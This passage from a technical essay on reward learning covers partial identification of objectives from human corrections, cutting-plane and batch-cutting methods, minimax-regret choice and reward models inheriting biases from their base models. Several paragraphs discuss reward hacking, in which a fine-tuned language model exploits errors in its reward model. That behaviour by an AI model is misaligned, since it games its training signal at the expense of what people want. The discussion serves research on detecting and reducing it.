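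Each inequality keeps only the part of the square on one side of a straight line, and that side is called a *half-space*. Both lines pass through the point where l and n are zero, so weights that satisfy both inequalities still satisfy them when halved. Pushes like these can therefore reveal the ratio of the weights but not their size.

### Cutting through the middle

Jin and colleagues base a learning method on such cuts. Their robot minimises a cost function, a weighted sum of features plus one term with a fixed weight, such as the squared distance from the goal. The fixed term sets the scale of the other weights. The robot picks trial weights, plans the best motion under them and waits for a push. It then discards every set of weights under which the push would not improve the motion.

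The plan is already the best one for the guessed weights, so under those weights a tiny push in any direction makes the plan no better or worse. The cut therefore always passes through the guess. If the guess were near the edge of the set, a push might remove only a small part of the set, so the robot guesses the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside it. With r weights, each push then removes at least 1/r of the set's volume, whatever the push's direction.

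The method stops once the volume is no larger than that of a cube with sides 2ε. If every weight starts within R of zero, this takes at most

K = r log(R/ε) / [−log(1 − 1/r)]

corrections. In a pendulum simulation with four weights, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, the limit was 55. With eight weights it would be 235, and with 1,000 it would be about 3.9 million.

The weight on a feature that no plan or push changes, such as politeness in the earlier example, stays unknown even as the volume shrinks to zero.

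Seventeen volunteers tried the method in two simulated games, steering a robot arm around an obstacle and flying a quadrotor through a gate. They also used an older method that takes the size of each push into account. They played five rounds of each game with each method:

| Game | Information used | Success rate | Corrections per successful round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Direction | 98% | 3.7 |
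| Robot arm | Direction and size | 80% | 11.2 |
| Quadrotor | Direction | 94% | 3.3 |
| Quadrotor | Direction and size | 82% | 12.2 |

These successes don't show that the robots had learned the volunteers' objectives. The arm had five unknown weights, and four corrections guarantee only that the set of possible weights has shrunk to at most 41 percent of its original volume. Many different weights produce a path that misses the obstacle. In the pendulum simulation, the motion settled after about 10 corrections, but the weights took about 20. A robot that has passed the test could therefore still behave badly somewhere new.

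### When no objective fits

Suppose answer length is the only feature, and a person picks the longer answer to one prompt and the shorter answer to another. No weight on length satisfies both inequalities, so the set is empty and the model must be wrong, perhaps because the person cares about accuracy, which it leaves out. With many features the contradiction is harder to spot, but standard software for linear inequalities can detect it.

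The cutting-plane method never reaches an empty set, because each cut passes through a point inside the current set and so leaves part of it. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how a wrong model shows up instead when a robot is learning safety constraints. In model predictive control (MPC), a robot makes a new plan at every step. The robot in this paper already has a task objective and learns which motions a person considers unsafe. Each correction gives two inequalities. One requires the push to improve some mix of task performance and safety, and the other requires the current plan to still be safe, since people correct a robot before it crashes.

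Xie and colleagues prove that if the starting box of weights contains no weights the person would accept, the set of possible weights shrinks to zero volume on the edge of the box. Their algorithm therefore reports that the model is wrong if its final guess is very close to the edge. In a simulation, the true weights were 0.6 and 1, but the box allowed nothing above 0.8. The algorithm stopped after seven corrections, with its guesses moving toward the edge.

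This test can miss a mistaken correction. Such a correction cuts away the part of the box that contains the true weights, and later guesses can then gather along that cut, far from any edge of the box. Wrong corrections were the main reason the method failed when people used it.

When the box contained the true weights, the method needed an average of 12 corrections in the pendulum simulation, compared with 240 for a method that treated each correction as the exact direction of steepest improvement. Fifteen participants succeeded in 89 percent of trials in each of two simulated games, with about 16 corrections per success. They also taught a real robot arm to pour water while moving, succeeding 84 percent of the time with about 7 corrections.

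In one of the games, a drone had to fly through a gate to reach targets higher than the gate. The learned constraint matched the gate's top edge but not its bottom edge, because the drone never went near the bottom edge. Xie and colleagues expect the constraint to fail if someone puts a target below the gate. The corrections did not determine the bottom edge, although the algorithm returned a single constraint.

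### Tolerating false labels

A method that discards every objective inconsistent with any label will discard the true objective after one false label. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by collecting comparisons in batches. If at most 2 labels in a batch of 10 are false, the true reward function must agree with at least 8, so the algorithm discards only reward functions that agree with fewer. This keeps the true reward function in the set, though the set shrinks more slowly.

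They tested this with simulated labels, five runs per condition and reward functions represented by neural networks. The comparison method fits Bradley–Terry to all the labels. The table gives the reward that each method earned on three simulated control tasks:

| Task (score with the true reward) | Method | No false labels | 10% false | 20% false | 30% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole (149) | Bradley–Terry | 143 | 101 | 52 | 43 |
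| | Batch cutting | 138 | 137 | 131 | 111 |
| Walking (473) | Bradley–Terry | 444 | 421 | 402 | 277 |
| | Batch cutting | 459 | 441 | 447 | 417 |
| Standing up (210) | Bradley–Terry | 107 | 86 | 84 | 69 |
| | Batch cutting | 135 | 148 | 118 | 107 |

Batch cutting had the advantage of being given the true error rate, which developers would have to guess. On the walking task with 20 percent of labels false, a tolerance of 30 percent did little harm and a tolerance of zero did a lot, so guessing too high is safer than guessing too low.

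The guarantee also requires *every* batch to stay within the limit on false labels. If each label has an independent 20 percent chance of being false, a batch of 10 contains more than two false labels about 32 percent of the time. Over ten batches, the true reward would almost certainly fail at least one test. Allowing four false labels lowers the chance to about 3 percent per batch, but each batch then narrows the set less.

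No one can list all the neural networks that pass these tests, so Xie and colleagues keep a sample of 16 and plan with their average. This works well for choosing actions but poorly for finding the limits of the set, because 16 networks are unlikely to include the most extreme rewards that fit the data. The range they cover will usually be too narrow.

### Bounds on a single quantity

Developers often need just one number, such as how much better one answer is than another. They can find its lower and upper limits by minimising and maximising it over the set of possible objectives. If linear inequalities define the set, each of these problems is a *linear program*, which computers can solve quickly even with thousands of unknowns.

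Suppose we want the value of moving the robot arm 5 cm lower and 5 cm nearer, which is 5l + 5n. After the two pushes, this value could be anywhere from −3.5, at l = 0.3 and n = −1, to 7.5, at l = 1 and n = 0.5, so the person might like or dislike the move. If we bounded l and n separately and added the results, the lower limit would be −5, because it would combine l = 0 with n = −1, which the first push rules out.

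The calculation is harder for sequential choices. The algorithm searches over possible rewards for the reference action, which determine the rewards of all other actions. Any other assumptions researchers make about the rewards restrict this search. For each candidate, the algorithm must also solve for behaviour after the change, which makes the problem nonlinear.

*Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach for the many predictions that behaviour does not uniquely determine. If the target is a single number, such as average welfare, its identified set is an interval whose endpoints are found by minimising and maximising the target. These bounds are sharp, meaning that the data and assumptions cannot narrow them further. An earlier version, *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models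 and Counterfactuals* (2020), applies the method to simulated firms entering and leaving a market and to export decisions by Colombian manufacturers. Adding restrictions shrank the sets in both cases.

We can see the same effect with the two-room robot if we halve only the reward for going back to the kitchen. Suppose that staying in the kitchen earns nothing. Our calculations give these limits:

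| Assumed reward for going back | Chance of staying in the office after the change |
|---|---|
| Anything | 0 to 100% |
| Between −2 and 0 | 62 to 79% |
| Between −1 and 0 | 71 to 79% |

The second row may be enough for someone who only needs to know that the robot will stay more often than it leaves.

### Sampling error around a set

With limited data, the endpoints of an interval are estimates. The earlier interval for C's advantage over A, for example, was 0.31 to 2.10, and with 700 comparisons of A and C, the standard error of each endpoint is about 0.18.

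The usual approach extends the interval by 1.96 standard errors at each end, which gives −0.04 to 2.45. This contains the *whole* identified set in 95 percent of samples. In 2004, Guido Imbens and Charles Manski proposed an interval that contains the *true value* in 95 percent of samples. The true value can't be near both ends of a wide set at once, so only errors in one direction matter, and 1.645 standard errors are enough. The resulting interval, 0.02 to 2.40, excludes zero, so C ranks higher.

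The right multiplier depends on the width of the set. If Δ is the width and s is the standard error, the multiplier c solves

Φ(c + Δ/s) − Φ(−c) = 0.95,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As the set shrinks to a point, c rises from 1.645 to the usual 1.96.

These formulas assume that the estimated endpoints are roughly normally distributed. *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (Scheid, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which this holds for populations with an unknown mix of preferences. The goal is to predict choices from a menu nobody has faced, such as a streaming catalog with new titles. Many mixes are consistent with the observed choices, and each endpoint is the optimal value of a linear program over those mixes.

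When two restrictions tie, the estimated interval tends to be too narrow. For example, if both put the lower limit at 0.3, the estimated limit is the larger of two noisy numbers. If those numbers are independent with standard errors of 0.1, the estimated limit will be about 0.06 too high on average. Scheid and colleagues avoid this by assuming conditions that rule out ties.

They also warn against replacing all possible preferences with a short list. In the earlier example, 53 percent of reviewers chose A over C and nobody's gap was more than 5, so the average gap could be anything from 0.81 in favour of C to 1.31 in favour of A. If an analyst allows only gaps of −5, 0 and 5 to simplify the computation, the interval disappears, because every mix that fits the data has the same average, about 0.3 in favour of A. According to Scheid and colleagues, every value in the interval can come from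 a mix of at most r + 2 types, where r is the number of restrictions from the observed choices. A computer can therefore search for a few types instead of using a fixed list.

Sampling error can make an estimated set empty even when the model is correct. Kalouptsidi and colleagues test each candidate value by measuring how far the estimated choice probabilities are from the closest ones the model could produce with that value. A value stays in the set if sampling error could explain the distance. If no value passes, that is good evidence against the model.

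### What each assumption costs

Narrowing the identified set itself requires further assumptions or a different kind of data. The examples with base models below are our own calculations.

Econometricians often fix the payoff of one action, which Kang calls the *anchor action*, in every state. This leaves a single reward function, but it is the wrong one if the fixed payoff is wrong, as in the example of the firm. For a language-model agent, it would be wrong to assume that refusing a request is always worth zero, because refusing to explain how to treat a burn is worse than refusing to write a limerick. A range of possible payoffs is easier to defend than an exact value. If the two-room robot earns nothing for staying in the kitchen and between −0.5 and 0 for going back there, its reward for staying in the office is between 0.75 and 1.

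Developers can also reduce the number of unknowns by limiting the features on which the intended objective and the base objective may differ. With R/ε = 50, the cutting-plane method needs at most 372 corrections for ten features and at most 12 for two. However, if developers leave out a relevant feature, its effect can end up in the weight on an included one. For example, if accurate answers tend to be longer and accuracy isn't included, people who want accuracy will appear to want length. The set of possible objectives may never become empty, in which case nothing would reveal the mistake.

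A limit on α narrows every comparison for which the base model strongly favours one answer. Developers could estimate α by asking for a few overall judgements as well as corrections. Suppose that the residual is (0, 0, 3) and that 70 percent of people prefer A to C overall. By Bradley–Terry, 3 − 1.79α = −0.85, so α is 2.15. With this value, about 65 percent should prefer C to B, which developers can check. They could then use the same α for prompts where they have only corrections. This assumes that a single α fits all prompts, which is doubtful because a base model may vary its wording more in poems than in arithmetic for reasons unrelated to how much people care about the answer.

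Another option is to assume that the base model is already fairly good. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning make a similar assumption when they learn from experts who are suboptimal by a known amount. Here, we would assume that the base model's average reward under U is within some bound of the best answer's reward. With the same residual, the average falls short of C by 2.70 − 1.40α and short of A by 0.39α − 0.30. If neither shortfall can exceed 1, α must be between 1.21 and 3.36.

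The upper limit on α arises because a high α makes the differences between answers large, so the base model falls further short of the best answer by sometimes giving B or C. The corrections also limit how good the base model can be, since it is at least 0.35 short of the best answer under every α. If developers assumed that it was within 0.3, the set would be empty.

The weakness of this approach is that the size of the shortfall depends on U, which the developers are trying to learn. They could roughly estimate the shortfall by asking people to compare the base model's answers with the best that experts can write. If better answers exist that no expert thought of, the estimate will be too low.

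### Data that narrow the set

A second environment, such as the one with the jammed office door, can narrow the set even when data are limited. Suppose the two-room robot tries the jammed door in half of 400 observations, so the true share is probably between 45 and 55 percent. If staying in the kitchen earns nothing, the reward for going back is then between −0.4 and 0.4. Together with the assumption that going back is never rewarded, this range narrows the last prediction in the earlier table from 71–79 percent to 76–79 percent.

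This approach assumes that rewards stay the same across environments, which is reasonable for a robot with a fixed program but less so for people, who may become more cautious in a test or learn something new about what they want.

Corrections to several base models can reveal their temperatures if people mark only what each model gets wrong. Suppose a second base model gives A, B and C with probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and corrections to it produce a residual of (0, −0.69, 0.52). Both models must lead to the same U, so

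- comparing B with A gives −0.69α₁ = −0.69;
- comparing C with A gives 3 − 1.79α₁ = 0.52 + 0.69α₂.

Both temperatures are therefore 1, and U is (0, −0.69, 1.21). A fourth answer would add a third equation, which developers could use to test the model.

This works only if both base models are softmax optimisers with a single temperature each, and people correct them in the same way. The models' implied objectives also have to differ. Sampling from the first model at a higher temperature would make its answers more varied but leave its implied objective, and so the residual, unchanged. Two models with different training data are more promising, although they are also more likely to break the softmax assumption in different ways.

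### Choosing which pairs to compare

Developers also decide which questions to ask. A language model's answers cost little to generate, but human labels are expensive. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) propose generating a large pool of answers and asking people about only the most informative pairs. They prove that the choice of pairs affects the quality of the fine-tuned model through a single *information matrix*, which measures how precisely the labels determine the model's parameters in each direction. In tests on film reviews and on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, choosing pairs to improve this matrix made better use of labels than common alternatives.

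Under Bradley–Terry, one comparison gives p(1 − p) information about a reward gap, where p is the chance of choosing the first answer. This is 0.25 for a pair that people split evenly, such as A and B, and 0.0475 for a pair they split 95 to 5, such as A and C. Measuring the second gap as precisely as the first therefore takes between five and six times as many labels.

A comparison that connects two previously separate groups of answers shrinks the identified set, but greater precision doesn't. Han and colleagues draw their pool of answers from the base model, so it will usually lack the rare answers that are most valuable to connect.

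The 2025 method from Xie and colleagues targets the set more directly by selecting a pair only if the sampled reward functions differ enough on which option is better, so that either answer rules some of them out. This sped up learning on the walking task. But these pairs may also be hard for people to judge, in which case the most informative questions would produce the most false labels.

### Adding assumptions one at a time

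Manski's law of decreasing credibility applies to every assumption here, since each one narrows the set and gives a reader another reason to doubt the result. Better questions and second environments are attractive partly because they replace some assumptions with data. For the assumptions that remain, developers can show how the conclusion changes as they add each one. This table does so for the residual of (0, 0, 3):

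| Assumptions | Possible α | U(C) − U(A) | Possible best answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax choice with α of zero or more | 0 or more | 3 or less | A or C |
| The base model is also within 1 of optimal | 1.21 to 3.36 | −3.02 to 0.83 | A or C |
| α is also at most 1.5 | 1.21 to 1.50 | 0.31 to 0.83 | C |
| α is also exactly 1 | None | None | None |

Readers can stop at the last row they believe. The conclusion that C is better first appears in the third row and depends on the limit of 1.5, so anyone who thinks α could be 2 should reject it. The last row shows why the order is useful. Developers who started by setting α to 1 would have reported that C was better by exactly 1.21, without noticing that this contradicts their belief that the base model is within 1 of optimal.

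## Choosing what to do when the objective is known only as a set

Developers who can justify only a range of 0.5 to 3 for α don't know whether A or C is the better answer, but the model still has to answer the prompt. More data of the same kind won't help, so they need a rule for choosing an answer when several objectives are possible. As before, suppose (0, 0, 3) is only the residual, so U for A, B and C is (0, −0.69α, 3 − 1.79α).

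They can at least discard B, because A beats it by 0.69α, which is positive throughout the range. B is *dominated*, meaning that another option is at least as good under every possible objective and better under at least one. Dominitz and Manski report near consensus that people should discard dominated options, but no agreement on how to choose among the rest.

### Rules that disagree

*Maximin* picks the option with the highest worst-case reward. Its choice depends on which option we measure rewards against, because U has a free constant that could differ for each α. If we measure relative to A, A is always worth 0 and C could be worth −2.38, so maximin picks A. If we measure relative to C instead, C is always worth 0 and A could be worth −2.10, so maximin picks C. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) avoids this problem by stating its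 guarantees in terms of comparison probabilities, which don't depend on the constant.

*Minimax regret* picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Leonard Savage suggested it in 1951 as a less pessimistic alternative to maximin. It compares options under the same α, so the constant cancels. A's largest regret is 2.10, at α = 0.5, and C's is 2.38, at α = 3, so a model that must always give the same answer should give A. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) gives an equivalent test for two options: add the upper and lower limits of the difference and choose by the sign of the sum.

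A model can also vary its answers. If it gives C with probability p and A otherwise, its expected regret is 2.10(1 − p) at α = 0.5 and 2.38p at α = 3. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

p = 2.10 / (2.10 + 2.38) = 0.47.

Manski gives the same formula for a planner who can split a population between two treatments.

| Policy | Regret at α = 0.5 | Regret at α = 3 |
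|---|---|---|
| Always A | 2.10 | 0 |
| Always C | 0 | 2.38 |
| Base model | 2.00 | 0.86 |
| Fine-tuned model, β = 1 | 0.69 | 1.85 |
| C 47 percent of the time, otherwise A | 1.12 | 1.12 |

Regret is always highest at one end of the range or the other, so the table shows every policy's worst case. The 1.12 is an average over many answers. Someone who asks once gets either A or C, and that answer could be worse than the other by as much as 2.10 or 2.38.

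*Bayesian* decision-makers assign a probability to each objective and pick the option with the highest average reward. If we spread probability evenly over α, C is worse than A by 0.14 on average. If we spread it evenly over log α, so that the interval from 0.5 to 1 is as probable as the interval from 1 to 2, C is better by 0.50. Either prior could seem neutral, and we cannot choose between them using data, however much we collect. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) describes this sensitivity as a general feature of partial identification, and studies decision rules that protect against the worst of a set of priors. A single prior is more convincing if developers have measured α for similar base models.

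### Regret over many steps

With three answers, we can find the minimax-regret policy by hand. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) shows how to compute it for an agent that takes many actions, when linear inequalities define the set of possible rewards. The method alternates between two calculations. The first finds the best policy against a short list of threats, each a possible reward function paired with a rival policy. The second finds the threat that gives this policy the most regret and adds it to the list. The method stops when no new threat gives the policy more regret than those already listed.

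In the running example, suppose the search starts with the policy of always giving A. Its worst threat is C at α = 0.5, with a regret of 2.10. Against that threat alone, the best policy is to always give C, whose worst threat is A at α = 3. Against both threats, the best policy is the 47 percent mix, and no other α gives that mix more regret.

Regan and Boutilier can't work backwards one step at a time, as ordinary planning does, because doing so would allow a different worst-case reward at each step and so overstate the regret. Their second calculation is slow for large problems because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state, so they also test a faster approximation.

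### Fitting the loss to the job

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, generalise minimax regret to any use of a learned reward. They call the identified set of rewards the *feasible set*, F. An application consists of a set of possible outputs x and a loss L(r, x), which is the harm from choosing x if r is the true reward. They choose the output that solves

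**min over x of max over r in F of L(r, x).**

The value of this expression is the most that the chosen output can lose, provided the true reward is in F. Lazzati and Metelli call it the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for the application. It serves as a certificate, because developers can compute it before deploying anything and decide whether they can accept it. The best output and its certificate both depend on the job. For α between 0.5 and 3, we get:

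| Job | Loss | Best output | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the prompt | Regret | C 47 percent of the time, otherwise A | 1.12 |
| Estimate C's advantage over A | Size of the error | −0.14 | 2.24 |
| Estimate α | Size of the error | 1.75 | 1.25 |

Skalse and colleagues, in contrast, test whether every reward in the set leads to the same result. Lazzati and Metelli point out that this can be too strict. Suppose three actions are worth either (1, 0, 0) or (0.9, 1, 0). The best action differs between the two rewards, so the data fail the test, yet always taking the first action loses at most 0.1. The best mix of the first two actions takes the first 91 percent of the time and loses at most 0.09. Lazzati and Metelli mistakenly suggest that an equal mix would improve on always taking the first action, but it would lose 0.5 under the first reward.

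The Rob-ReL algorithm handles one kind of application, estimating how much better one policy is than another. It accepts demonstrations from someone within a known distance of optimal, along with error-free comparisons of trajectories or whole policies. Each gives a convex constraint on the reward, and the difference between two policies is linear in the reward. Rob-ReL therefore searches for the smallest difference, m, and the largest, M, that the constraints allow. At each step it adjusts the reward to lower the difference when seeking m, or raise it when seeking M, then increases the penalty on any constraint that the reward violates. Its estimate is the midpoint, (M + m)/2, and its certificate is half the width of the range, (M − m)/2.

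Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, the true error is at most the certificate plus ε and the reported certificate is within ε of the correct one. The number of samples and steps grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Halving ε takes about four times as many samples. The proof requires some reward to satisfy every constraint with some margin, and halving that margin also quadruples the number of samples needed. A constraint such as "the gap between C and A is exactly 3" leaves no margin, so the guarantee doesn't cover it unless developers allow some tolerance.

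In the Rob-ReL experiment, a simulated person, Alice, assigns values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to a ball, a square and a triangle that lie along a three-lane road. Rob-ReL has to estimate how much she prefers a policy that always steers right to one that always steers left. The true answer is 0.39. From one demonstration, two policy comparisons and three trajectory comparisons, Rob-ReL finds that the answer lies between −0.62 and 1.02. Its estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, with a certificate that the error is at most 0.82. An algorithm that picked an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

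The experiment illustrates the method but hardly tests it, because Rob-ReL had the exact policies and effects of actions, so there was no sampling error. The limits show that six pieces of feedback weren't enough to establish which policy Alice prefers. An algorithm that returned only 0.20 would not have shown this.

### A choice outside the set

Most reward-learning algorithms return one reward from the feasible set and treat it as the true one. An earlier version of Lazzati and Metelli's *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) shows that this can be a poor choice. In its example, a driver who is late does 100 km/h on a road with a limit of 50. The driver may always speed, or may speed only when late. On a day with time to spare, the driver would do 100 under the first explanation and 50 under the second. Predicting either speed risks an error of 50, while predicting 75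 limits the error to 25, even though 75 is wrong under both explanations.

The same thing can happen when choosing actions. Suppose three actions are worth (1, 0, 0.5) under one possible reward and (0, 1, 0.5) under the other. The third action is always within 0.5 of the best, while either of the others could fall short by 1. But neither reward makes the third action best, and no average of the two makes it the only best action. An algorithm that must return one reward and then optimise it can therefore reach the third action reliably only by returning a reward that has been ruled out. Similarly, optimising for a single α cannot single out the 47 percent mix, because A and C tie at α = 1.67, which makes every mix of them optimal, and any other α favours one of them outright.

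How much the robust choice helps depends on the loss. When the loss behaves like a distance, as in the driving example, the robust choice at most halves the worst error. For planning, the improvement can be far larger. If the feedback shows only that a demonstrated policy is optimal, a reward of zero everywhere fits it, because that reward makes every policy optimal. An algorithm that plans with that reward might pick any policy, including the worst one. Planning with a reward that makes the demonstrated policy uniquely optimal incurs no loss.

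### Pessimism and reward-model ensembles

Some earlier methods also protected against the worst reward, but mainly to account for sampling error. Lazzati and Metelli cite work by Banghua Zhu and others that judges policies pessimistically over a confidence set of rewards. More comparisons shrink that set but not the range of α.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models instead of one. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two of their rules for combining the scores. One takes the lowest score that any model gives an answer, and the other lowers the scores of answers on which the models disagree, as measured by the variance of their scores. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that such rules can reduce overoptimization substantially,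 particularly when some labels are wrong.

Taking the lowest score brings back maximin's problem with constants. Suppose one model scores A at 0 and C at 2.10, and another scores them at 0 and −2.38. The lowest scores are 0 for A and −2.38 for C, so A wins. If we add 10 to both of the second model's scores, its predictions about comparisons stay the same, but the lowest scores become 0 and 2.10, so C wins. Developers can avoid this by subtracting each model's score for a common reference answer from its other scores, although the choice of reference can then affect the result.

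Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding*, found that reward models trained on the same data can disagree once a language model optimises one of them. The optimised model's answers scored no better on another of these reward models. Ensembles of reward models helped, especially when their members were pre-trained, not just fine-tuned, with different random seeds. But they did not eliminate *reward hacking*, in which a language model exploits errors in the reward, because all the members shared some errors.

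Agreement within an ensemble of reward models is no evidence that the objective is identified. An ensemble is a small sample of the rewards that fit the data, and its members tend to resemble each other. The data may allow any score from 0 to 8 for an answer that nobody compared, but if every member started from similar pre-training, they might all give it 7. In a more extreme case, reward models trained on enough residual corrections would all learn (0, 0, 3), but U(C) − U(A) could still be anywhere from −2.38 to 2.10 because the base temperature is unknown.

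### Accurate rewards and bad decisions

Developers usually check a reward model by its average error on held-out answers, but a small average error can still lead to a large regret. Suppose that people judged the full merits of the answers, so that U is (0, 0, 3). Suppose also that the earlier fourth answer, D, which the base model gives 1 percent of the time, is worth 0 but has a learned reward of 8. The learned reward is right for the other three answers, so its average error on the base model's answers is only 0.08. But fine-tuning with β = 1 raises D to 91 percent, as before, so the average true reward is only 0.18, compared with 0.30 for the base model and 2.07 after fine-tuning with the correct reward.

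The average error on the base model's answers is misleading because fine-tuning changes how often each answer occurs. A limit on the error for *every* answer would be enough, because if no score is off by more than ε, the highest-scoring answer is at most 2ε worse than the best one. But testing on the base model's answers can't establish such a limit for answers the base model rarely gives.

Low regret doesn't imply an accurate reward either, as the earlier politeness example showed. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) aims to learn each stakeholder's utility function, not just a good policy, because the available policies may change and a regret bound for one set of options generally doesn't hold for another. For example, if α is between 0.5 and 1.5, C has zero regret. If C later costs 1 more to produce, its advantage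 over A lies between −0.69 and 1.10, and the developers no longer know whether to choose A or C.

### Caution, cut-offs and the base model

A worst-case rule can be so cautious that the evidence never affects the choice. In *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024), a planner knows how well off people are under an existing policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, and what share prefer a new one, but not by how much. The new policy's average welfare in the worst case is always below the known average under the old policy, so a planner using maximin keeps the old policy however people vote. A planner using minimax regret adopts the new policy if the share who prefer it exceeds the average welfare under the old one, so 41 percent of the vote is enough when that average is 0.4.

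Minimax regret has its own weakness, which is that it depends heavily on where the set ends:

| Range of α | How often to give C | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.5 to 2 | 78% | 0.46 |
| 0.5 to 3 | 47% | 1.12 |
| 0.5 to 10 | 12% | 1.84 |

Someone who raises the upper limit to 10 just to be safe ends up giving A nearly all the time. Dominitz and Manski accept that the choice can vary markedly with the specified set. They warn that a set that is too small makes some reasonable options look dominated, while one that is too large ignores credible information, so they recommend putting the effort into justifying the set. That seems right, but it helps little when the evidence for an upper limit of 3 rather than 4 is weak.

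We can remove the dependence on the cut-off in this example by measuring each policy against the base model instead of the best answer. (This derivation is our own.) A policy's improvement over the base model is its gain in residual reward plus α times the change in the average of log π0. Giving C 22 percent of the time and A otherwise keeps that average at the base model's value of −0.90, so this mix beats the base model by 0.35 whatever α is. No policy can guarantee more if the range of α extends to both sides of 1.67, because at 1.67 even the best answers beat the base model by only 0.35.

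One objection to this rule is that it favours the base model, since a policy scores well by being safely better than that model. At α = 0.5, the 22 percent mix scores 1.65 less than always giving C. The 47 percent mix is never more than 1.12 below the best answer, but at α = 3 it is 0.25 worse than the base model. Which rule is better depends on whether doing worse than the base model is worse than missing an improvement. That may well be the case for a robot controller that people already rely on. For a raw text predictor, whose probabilities mostly reflect how many authors would write each answer, we see little reason to treat the base model's behaviour as the standard.

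### Asking instead of acting

A large certificate is a reason to ask for more feedback, and the framework also helps decide what to ask. Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the question whose least helpful answer reduces the certificate the most. If people's answers are error-free, the options in the running example compare as follows:

| Question | Certificate after the least helpful answer |
|---|---|
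| Is A or C better overall? | 0 |
| Is B or C better overall? | 1.00 |
| Is A or B better overall? | 1.12 |
| More corrections that record only the residual | 1.12 |

Regan and Boutilier similarly use the current minimax-regret solution to pick questions that could lower the regret. They ask whether the reward for some action in some state is at least a given number. They found this could produce good or even optimal policies while most of the reward function remained very imprecise.

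*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests the simpler approach of asking people to compare a reference policy with the policy that is best under the current reward. If both could still be optimal and the pair is nearly as informative as any other, total regret stays within a constant factor of what the most informative pair would achieve. In the running example, the base model's most likely answer is A and the learned reward favours C, so this approach would often lead to the best question in the table.

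Real judgements are noisy, so one judgement doesn't rule out any α, but it can still help a lot. Suppose someone compares A and C on their full merits, following Bradley–Terry, and the model then gives whichever answer that person preferred. If the true gap is d, the expected regret is d/(1 + exp(d)), which is never more than 0.28. Following the majority of three people lowers this maximum to 0.18. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) surveys minimax-regret rules for this problem, which combines noisy judgements with an unknown α.

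The first judgement therefore cuts the worst-case regret by 0.84 each time the model uses the result, and the next two together cut it by another 0.10. If we deduct 0.5 from the total reward for each judgement collected, one judgement is worth collecting for a prompt that comes up once, but three are not. If the prompt comes up 1,000 times, the two extra judgements add a deduction of 1 and could reduce total regret by about 100.

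Developers can also shrink the certificate without collecting more feedback, by adopting a stronger assumption. Lazzati and Metelli prefer more feedback where it is available, because a stronger assumption reduces the measurable error but may introduce a larger one that developers can't measure. For example, narrowing the assumed range of α to between 0.5 and 1.5 lowers the certificate from 1.12 to zero. The model then always gives C, which loses 2.38 if α is really 3.

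## Tests on language models

The experiments below show that the base model affects what developers learn from corrections, though they don't estimate the model's base temperature, which developers rarely know. Part of this effect is missing from the formulas so far, and it arises because a reward model usually starts as a language model. Developers replace the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single score, then train the model on comparisons. The reward model therefore begins with whatever associations the language model learned from its training text.

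### Scoring every word

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those associations survive training. It used exhaustive token search, in which a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work had applied this method to two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same comparisons. The one built on Gemma, Google's family of open models, gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while the one built on Llama, Meta's family, scored "Freedom" highest.

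To measure the difference, Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. They used 54 wordings of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They compared how the models ranked words from a psychological dictionary, which sorts words into *agency* (individual goals, such as "success") and *communion* (relationships, such as "friends").

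On questions about the best thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma ones did, and the Gemma reward models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on questions about the worst thing, so the models weren't just scoring certain words higher whatever the question. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a medium effect. If ranks are normally distributed, a random draw from the higher group ranks above one from the lower group about 61 percent of the time.

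The top of the ranking matters most for training, because a language model will learn to produce the answers that score highest. For the Gemma reward models, the ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of 5 communion words and no agency words. Even the Llama reward models had more communion words than agency words in the top ten, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3.

A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. For example, Llama reward models ranked authority words higher than Gemma models did as answers to both the best-thing and worst-thing questions, which looks more like a tendency to score those words highly than a value. The ten models also differed in more than their base. Three of the four Gemma reward models had 27 billion parameters, while no Llama model had more than 8 billion, and several developers had trained them in different ways.

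### Tracing the difference to the base models

If the reward models inherited these preferences, the language models they came from should show them too. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists. They found the same pattern in both the instruction-tuned and base versions.

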